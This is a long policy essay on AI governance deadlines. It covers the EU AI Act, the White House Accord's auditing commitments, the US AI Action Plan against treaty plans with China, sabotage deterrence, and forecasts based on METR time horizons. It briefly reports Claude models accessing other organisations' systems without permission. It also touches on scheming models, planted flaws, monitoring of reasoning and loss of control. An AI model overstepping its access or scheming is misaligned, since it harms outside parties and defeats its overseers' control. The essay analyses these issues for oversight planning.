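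Developers thus had 23 days with the final code instead of three months. This did little harm, mainly because the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, which gave companies nearly 13 months between reading the code and facing a possible fine. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Omnibus did not change that date. Companies had also seen three drafts before the final code, so little in it surprised them.

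The code was easier to write than the standards. It concerned a small number of developers, and it could describe good processes without specifying tests for every kind of product. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, consulting about a thousand participants without needing their agreement. If the experts had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own. The law set both dates before the guidance existed, and the one that was kept had a faster way of producing the guidance, a fallback and a year's grace before penalties.

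### The Accord's dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so it has nothing to do with the superintelligence that ControlAI wants to ban.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for frontier models:

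1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

The structure is sensible, and each layer depends on the one before it. A company has to build controls before an auditor can assess them, and a board committee can't oversee an audit that hasn't happened.

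The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement. The table's last column is an inference about what an outsider could reasonably check once each date arrives.

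| Date | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who is on it, whom they report to and what they can stop |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The contract, its scope and the access it gives |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the steps are specific and dated |
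| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the standards exist and the controls meet them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance | Whether it met and what evidence it saw |

The companies have four weeks from the meeting to do the first three. Anthropic may have little left to do on the second, since it has already hired Accenture and let METR's evaluators in. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and meeting a deadline for hiring someone can't answer that question.

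### What auditors can do before the standards arrive

Setting the deadline before the standards is more reasonable than it looks, because companies only have to hire their auditors by 31 December, and Stan notes that no date has been set for finishing an audit. In January, auditors could usefully list the controls a company already has and test whether they work as the company describes. They could also look into past failures and check whether the company has fixed the faults that caused them, which doesn't require an agreed standard. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and similar incidents during testing at OpenAI and Meta.

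Auditors can't judge whether a company's controls are good enough, because nobody has yet settled what "good enough" means. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Financial auditors, however, check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. The Accord's January standards are "internal", so each company may be free to write its own. A company with weak standards could then pass its audit more easily than one with demanding standards, and the two results would not be comparable.

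Signing the contract before the standards exist creates another problem, because the contract sets what the auditor may examine. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that readers mistake for approval of the whole system. If companies sign in December, they should at least include a right to widen the scope once the standards are in place.

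A company that wants help writing those standards during January should get it from someone other than its new auditors. The auditors would probably make the standards easier to test, but Desai also warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not be objective about them afterwards, and much the same applies to a firm that audits against a standard it wrote.

The supply of auditors is also a constraint. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Large accounting firms avoid that complaint but may know less about how models misbehave. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A method that an auditor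 agrees to in December may therefore soon need replacing.

The board review is the worst timed of the five. Its target date is also the deadline for the standards, so a committee could meet on time but before the standards are final, with at most a few weeks of outside work to consider. The companies only have to "aim" for the meeting, so they could easily hold a second one later, when there is more to review.

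### Whether a fixed date gets the work started

People usually defend early deadlines by arguing that nobody would start without them, and both official timetables offer some support for this. The Accord's signatories made their commitments in September without saying when they would carry them out, and there was no schedule until a meeting was held about dates. In Brussels, the drafters finished the code three weeks before the duties began, which they probably would not have done without a fixed date. CEN and CENELEC took their emergency measures ten months before the August 2026 deadline.

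A deadline puts pressure on those who suffer if it is missed. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, those were the companies that had to comply, while the standards bodies faced no fine for being late. Many of the experts who write the standards also work for companies that will have to follow them. Even if they didn't delay on purpose, a late standard gave their employers a good argument for postponing the law. The deadline got the work started and sped it up near the end, but it couldn't make a consensus process finish in less than two years.

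Postponing a deadline also makes the next one less credible. A company deciding in 2027 how much to spend on compliance will remember that the Commission ruled out a pause and then proposed one within five months. It may reasonably expect another extension and put off preparing, and if enough companies do so, their lack of preparation will become an argument for granting one.

The Accord's deadlines are less serious to miss and easier to correct, because the agreement creates no legal duties and Trump described it as only morally binding. The administration could fix most of the ordering and still start early if it kept 31 December for hiring, used January for an inventory of existing controls, and set a later date for the first audit against a standard that all six companies share.

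The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but none of the five dated commitments requires a common standard. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could write the common standard, but is unlikely to do so by 31 January. Until that standard exists, the Accord's greatest weakness is that an auditor can report that a company follows its own rules but has no agreed basis for judging whether those rules are strict enough.

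## America's AI Action Plan and the treaty plans: early steps that conflict

In July 2025, fourteen months before the Accord, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, a much longer plan. Its introduction describes the US as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and presents the plan as a roadmap to win. The treaty plans require the US to spend the same few years preparing to limit AI jointly with China. Several of the Action Plan's early steps would make that harder, but a treaty would need some of the others anyway.

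### Working back from leadership

A country can't finish achieving a lead, because a lead depends on where its rivals are. The White House set no date for winning and didn't define what winning would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a clear goal, which is why nobody talks about a GDP race. They consider the goal of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country. The Action Plan is mostly about a milder goal. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), its premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the benefits for decades.

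The plan still contains a backward chain. The largest ecosystem requires the best models and customers around the world. The models require chips and data centres, which require electricity, and building any of this requires permits and skilled workers. The White House states one of these dependencies outright, saying that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built up its grid, and that AI dominance depends on reversing that trend.

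The early steps fall under three pillars:

- **Innovation.** Agencies remove regulations that slow AI down, encourage companies to release open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and get better at evaluating AI systems.
- **Infrastructure.** They speed up environmental permits for data centres, offer federal land for them, and expand the grid and domestic chipmaking.
- **Diplomacy and security.** They sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, tighten export controls against rivals, and test frontier models for national security risks.

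Most of the recommendations in America's AI Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), name an agency to do the work but set no deadline. The treaty plans tend to set deadlines without saying who must meet them. Plan A, for example, has dates for almost everything, but makes no organisation responsible for having its verification equipment ready.

### What the first year produced

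The Wilson Center audited the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and couldn't verify the other 33 from public information. "Completed" is a modest standard, because it means an agency has produced the required public output, such as a document or programme.

Agencies made the most progress on tasks they could complete by publishing something. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, has published evaluations of several Chinese models. Construction has gone more slowly. The Department of Energy selected four federal sites for data centres, and two projects entered a faster permitting process, but the audit found no completed data centre or new power supply that resulted from the plan. The Commerce Department received 78 applications to its AI export programme and had not publicly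 chosen any.

The federal sites are at an early enough stage that officials can still change what gets built there. This doesn't mean that American AI is growing slowly, since companies have kept building on their own land.

### Where the steps conflict

| Subject | Early step in the Action Plan | What the treaty plans need in the same years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Keep the best ones out of China | Trace every large group of chips, including China's |
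| Data centres | Build them as fast as possible | A cap on training (MIRI), or growth that both countries can monitor (Plan A) |
| Research and models | Protect companies' secrets, but encourage open-weight releases | Restricted research (MIRI), or published research on both sides (Plan A) |
| The American lead | Keep it | A halt by everyone (MIRI), or rivals at similar levels (Plan A) |

The conflict over chips is smaller than it looks. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in China must now identify their end users, and that exporters need extra licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule is meant to deny Chinese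 companies access to the chips, but the records would also help anyone who later had to trace them.

A ban on selling chips to China reduces the number of American chips there, but smuggling makes the remaining ones harder to find. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is far below the highest claims but close to the 500,000 H100 equivalents in Plan A's covert project. Inspectors could use the records of licensed sales in 2029, but smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify theirs. Licensed sales of tracked chips would be better for a treaty, though they would give China more computing power before one was in place.

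China may not want the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese AI companies want the computing power, but the government's security hawks don't want to depend on American technology.

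This matters for MIRI's treaty, which relies on a few companies outside China making nearly all the advanced chips. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. That is probably true, but if Beijing is reluctant to buy even the chips it is allowed to buy, relaxing the curbs wouldn't stop it from building its own industry. Controls on chipmaking equipment are more useful to a treaty than controls on chips, because they slow the growth of a second supply chain that inspectors would have to monitor. The Action Plan would extend these controls to the components of chipmaking machines.

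The data-centre conflict depends on the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, each new site adds chips that inspectors have to find and that the operator may have to switch off. Under Plan A, which allows monitored growth, the problem is mainly how the sites are designed. The Department of Energy could require companies building on federal land to leave space for network taps and audit rooms. This would cost little at the planning stage and wouldn't commit the US to a treaty.

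The Action Plan is less consistent about secrecy. Agencies are supposed to help AI companies protect their technology from spies and insiders, but also to encourage open-weight models, which Chinese companies can download. The White House accepts this because it hopes American open models will become global standards. Secrecy would interfere less with a treaty because it can be reversed. A company that keeps its methods secret in 2026 can still publish them in 2030 in return for Chinese openness, as Plan A would require, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

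The conflict over America's lead in AI would remain under any design. Bessent told CNBC that staying ahead was American companies' best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this is unlikely to accept Plan A.

### Steps that serve both

Chip tracking is the shared step closest to becoming law. The Action Plan recommends exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify chip locations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could implement the requirement. Nvidia's industry association had publicly called it "potentially infeasible".

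In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, reports that Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act and expects to publish the final text this month. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking. If the bill became law at the end of December, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027, more than a year before the deal in Plan A. Rehman also objects that the bill would allow "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

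Even if the Act worked perfectly, a treaty would need more. The Act covers only chips that companies export or move around abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about the chips inside the US, nor would American officials learn about the chips that China makes for itself. But it would give engineers several years of experience with tracking devices and with people trying to defeat them.

Protecting model weights is also useful with or without a treaty, because a stolen model can erase a country's lead, and can equally ruin a treaty if it ends up with someone who hasn't signed. The Action Plan calls for new standards for government data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states. But a treaty would have to let foreign inspectors check sites that engineers had built to keep foreign governments out. Cankaya's sealed audit room is one answer, but it is much easier to include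 in a standard now than to add to finished buildings.

Better evaluations would help the US judge its rivals' progress, and under a treaty would help both countries decide which models were too dangerous. The two governments have already started to discuss evaluations. Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They can exchange only so much, since a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons reveals which parts of the work are hard.

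The Action Plan obviously omits research on verification. It includes a programme on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, but none of its recommendations covers equipment that could show a rival what a data centre is computing. The administration has its own reason to want such equipment, because its November rule relies on overseas data centres to report truthfully who is using their chips. A device that checked those reports would make the rule easier to enforce. CAISI, which IFP wants to help lead its verification consortium, could fund the research as export enforcement without anyone in Washington having to endorse a treaty.

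### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a route that needs neither an American victory nor a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power can accept a rival dominating the world through AI, or losing control of an AI while trying, so each will threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

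In the strategy's other two parts, countries cooperate to keep chips and powerful models away from terrorists and small hostile states, and continue to compete economically and militarily, partly by making more chips at home. Most of the Action Plan would fit easily within this strategy.

For the threat to work, several things have to be in place:

1. Each country can see enough of the other's projects to notice a bid for dominance.
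2. Both know which actions would provoke a response, and how the response would escalate.
3. Each has the means to disable a project, from covert cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres.
4. The data centres are far from cities, so that a strike wouldn't kill large numbers of people.

A country can't deter a project it doesn't know about, so visibility has to come first. Barnett and Scher also say a stable standoff requires both visibility and the ability to sabotage, and note that countries could deliberately increase either. Hendrycks and colleagues want some transparency into data centres to provide this visibility. Their approach therefore needs some of the same monitoring as a treaty, although spies could supply part of it.

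Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but this seems premature. They list defining escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. Without an agreed threshold, each side has to guess what the other will tolerate, and the Action Plan shows how those guesses could go badly wrong. The White House seems to use "global dominance" mainly to mean dominance in markets and technical standards, but an official in Beijing has no way to confirm this and could read the phrase as the kind of bid for AI dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

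Better security also complicates the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect model weights from rogue actors, but defences that keep out a skilled criminal gang will also hinder a Chinese or American cyberattack. As those defences improve, covert sabotage becomes less reliable, and a government that wants to stop a project is left with more violent options. Barnett and Scher were right to rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

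### What China says it wants, and the talks so far

In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That goal is compatible with a treaty but doesn't imply any limit on how capable AI may become. China also has goals that have little to do with safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judges that Beijing wants to prevent new American export controls and gain time. Lee expects China to support guardrails while speeding up its work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

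| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | At a summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agree to start government talks on AI |
| September | Officials hold a first AI dialogue; the leaders then agree to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting incidents |
| 16 November | The US restricts China's remote access to American chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI |
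| Mid-December | They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that the September dialogue took place within the two countries' trade negotiations. Those talks were already running, which helped the dialogue happen. But this arrangement also lets either side trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, and trade officials aren't the people who would certify monitoring equipment.

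The next round was due in November, and it's unclear whether it took place. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel. The channel would be useful under MAIM, where a government whose training run fails needs to find out quickly whether the cause was a bug or an attack.

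The talks may also help the US compete. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that the talks offer a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something too, and both a treaty and deterrence work better if each side knows roughly what the other has.

So far the agreements have not required either country to give up any of its position. Trump accepted the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The rule on remote access came out on the day he left for Asia. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit.

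### Lead first or deal first

People who would build a lead first argue that a country well ahead can slow down to make its AI safe without being overtaken. It can also offer its rival a tie, as Plan A does with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give another argument for it. If alignment research depends on having capable models to study and to help with the work, slowing down may not make anyone much safer.

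The best recent evidence for this side is China's reaction to Mythos, the powerful model that Anthropic released to a limited group in the spring. Lee writes that Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype, then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. She thinks this American advance gave Beijing a real incentive to discuss rules on misuse and crisis communication.

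However, Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If each side thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, both may wait for better terms.

The case against racing is easiest to see as a game between two countries. The version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing is a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

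Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner, because it makes a preventive war or the loss of control over an AI more likely. As a hypothetical example of how this could change the game, suppose the extra danger lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 points if one races and by 3 points if both do.

| What happens | Original score | Score after the extra danger |
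| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

The best choice now depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, holding back scores 3 and racing scores 2.5. If the rival races, racing is slightly less bad than holding back. Each country would hold back if it were confident the other would too, so verification could be enough to end the race. If the danger were half as large, racing would again be the better choice in both cases, and a deal would need penalties as well as verification. Much of the dispute over which steps should come first therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous racing is.

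Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country influences whether its rival decides to race. This is a fair criticism of the Action Plan, which treats the race as a fact to respond to. A Chinese planner who reads that the US intends to achieve global dominance has one more reason to speed up.

The lead-first argument also has a timing problem. Scher and colleagues estimated a lead of about six months, but certifying shared equipment may take years, so the lead could run out first if the work starts only when the US is ready to negotiate. Work on chip tracking, secure data centres, evaluations and verification research would have to go on during the race, and people on either side of the dispute could support starting it now.

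The plans would still conflict over the US lead in AI. To reach a deal, someone in Washington would have to decide that the lead was large enough and trade it away, and the Action Plan includes no such step. Its end state is leadership, so an official who gave up the lead in exchange for Chinese limits would have failed by the plan's own measure.

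## How roadmaps turn capability forecasts into deadlines

The time officials in Washington have to make that decision depends on when AI will be able to do what the treaty plans are meant to prevent. Nobody knows when that will be, so planners forecast the date and subtract the time it takes to put a safeguard in place. This gives the latest date that work on the safeguard can start.

Verification equipment is a good test case because many plans depend on it. If the work takes one to two years, as Scott Alexander reported for Plan A, three published dates lead to very different deadlines for starting it.

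| Forecast arrival | What would arrive | Latest start for a two-year project | Latest start for a one-year project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2027 (Anthropic) | AI that could automate or enormously speed up the work of top research teams | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
| March 2028 (OpenAI) | An automated AI researcher | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| End of 2028 (Kokotajlo, in July 2026) | Full automation of AI research | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |

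It is already too late to start a one-year or two-year project and finish by Anthropic's date. To meet OpenAI's date, a one-year project has to start within three months, and a two-year project had to start nine months ago. To meet Kokotajlo's date, a one-year project can start up to a year from now, but a two-year project has to start now.

The three dates describe different capabilities. OpenAI might announce an automated researcher while people still decided what it should study, and Kokotajlo wouldn't count that as full automation. The dates also differ in kind. Anthropic gives the earliest date it considers plausible, and OpenAI gives a target. Kokotajlo's date, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report, was a median. A planner whose equipment is ready exactly then has an even chance of being late.

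### The chance of being ready

Suppose work starts on date S and takes a time L, and the dangerous capability arrives on date A. The safeguard is ready in time only if A comes after S + L:

P(ready) = P(A > S + L)

To use this, a planner needs a probability for each possible arrival date. For example, full automation might have a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 65 per cent by the end of 2029. The 2028 figure is Kokotajlo's median from July, and the other two are invented.

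| Work starts | Lead time | Ready by | Chance of being ready in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | 1 year | End of 2027 | 75% |
| January 2027 | 2 years | End of 2028 | 50% |
| January 2028 | 1 year | End of 2028 | 50% |
| January 2028 | 2 years | End of 2029 | 35% |

If the two lead times are equally likely, starting in January 2027 gives a 62.5 per cent chance, and waiting a year cuts that to 42.5 per cent. No row is close to certainty, even though a one-year project that starts in January 2027 begins a year before its latest start date.

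The calculation treats arrival and lead time as unrelated, which may be wrong. If AI advances quickly, it could also speed up the engineering, so an early arrival might come with a shorter lead time. AI would help much more with building prototypes than with getting American and Chinese officials to certify the same equipment.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Many arrival forecasts rely on the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR introduced in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes people two hours.

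METR (2026) noted in a January update that the best horizon in the first dataset doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, though they come from different sets of tasks.

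Small differences in the doubling time have large effects on deadlines. Going from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings. Models would get there around October 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, but not until the summer of 2030 at the old rate of seven months.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

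Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts more doubt on growth when horizons were that short than on recent growth.

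The bigger problem is that the tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no algorithm can score, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and models are improving on these too, but from a low level. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of directing AI research, so this is good evidence that full automation is further away than a 27-hour horizon might suggest.

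Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean they lagged by about 18 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's figure is growing more slowly than that, so the gap is widening. But the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

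### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues forecast that during 2027 AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. They called this "roughly our median guess" and thought it could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again, and the milestone they are forecasting has also changed.

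| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AI better than people at all tasks | 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

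An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists, roughly, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The AI 2027 scenario at first looked too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because new models kept to METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the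 automated coder's arrival forward by about six months. Nobody can measure the horizon an automated coder needs, so the change reflected how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead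 and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4 per cent. Their methods now gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, and the forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

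They were right to take such a large surprise seriously, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it wasn't certain. That makes full automation in the first weeks of 2027 look doubtful, but it doesn't rule out the dramatic speed-up that Anthropic's forecast also covers.

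Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original prediction, although the harder tasks make this a loose comparison.

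The plans tied to these forecasts have changed less than the forecasts. Plan A, as published in July, has the US and China making their deal in 2029, which would be more than a year too late if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first, with an international agreement to follow. That order makes sense because companies can pause without equipment that both governments trust, and a pause could give engineers the year or two they need to develop it. Anthropic revised its roadmap in October but left its main security goal at July 2027.

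The November forecast also lowers the chance of being ready, even though the project is the same. If "probably 2027" means a 60 per cent chance of arrival by the end of that year, a one-year project that starts in January has a 40 per cent chance of finishing in time, down from 75 per cent in the earlier example.

### Three deadlines and how people chose them

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and to enforce those limits. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. Its organisers chose the date because they thought the chance to intervene effectively might soon disappear, not because of an estimate of how long the work would take. Suitable meetings were also scheduled for 2026, including an AI summit in India in February and a UN dialogue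 in Geneva in July.

Fifteen months may be enough time to negotiate a treaty. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals, in nine months across 1986 and 1987, though they had already spent several years on an earlier convention. Enforcement is harder. If limits on computing need new verification equipment that takes one to two years to develop, engineers had to start between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The call therefore came in time only if the shorter estimate was right and engineers started almost immediately.

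Less than four weeks remain, and governments have announced no such agreement. The closest is probably the November agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in major military decisions. It covers one plausible red line but has no published means of enforcement.

Dario Amodei set the second deadline in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He worked back from a forecast that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also bet that researchers would have a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. By his own figures, the finished tool could arrive three or more years after the AI it was meant to diagnose, and the 2027 goal was for a partial version.

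Interpretability has since become a regular part of Anthropic's alignment assessments, which is real progress. Whether it detects "most" problems is hard to judge, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to compare against. In an exercise that Amodei described, several teams found a flaw that researchers had planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools. But this exercise, like Leike's test on a deliberately deceptive model, may not show how well the tools find flaws that nobody planted. None of the remaining dated goals in Anthropic's roadmap covers interpretability, so this deadline may well pass without anyone announcing a result.

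The third date was an assumption in "What's the short timeline plan?", a January 2025 post by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. He asked what companies would do if AI that could replace their top researchers arrived in about 2027, which he thought plausible enough that they should have detailed public plans for it. At a minimum, he wrote, companies would need to keep the model weights secure and know that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly wasn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. He assumed no major research breakthroughs and relied mostly on existing methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

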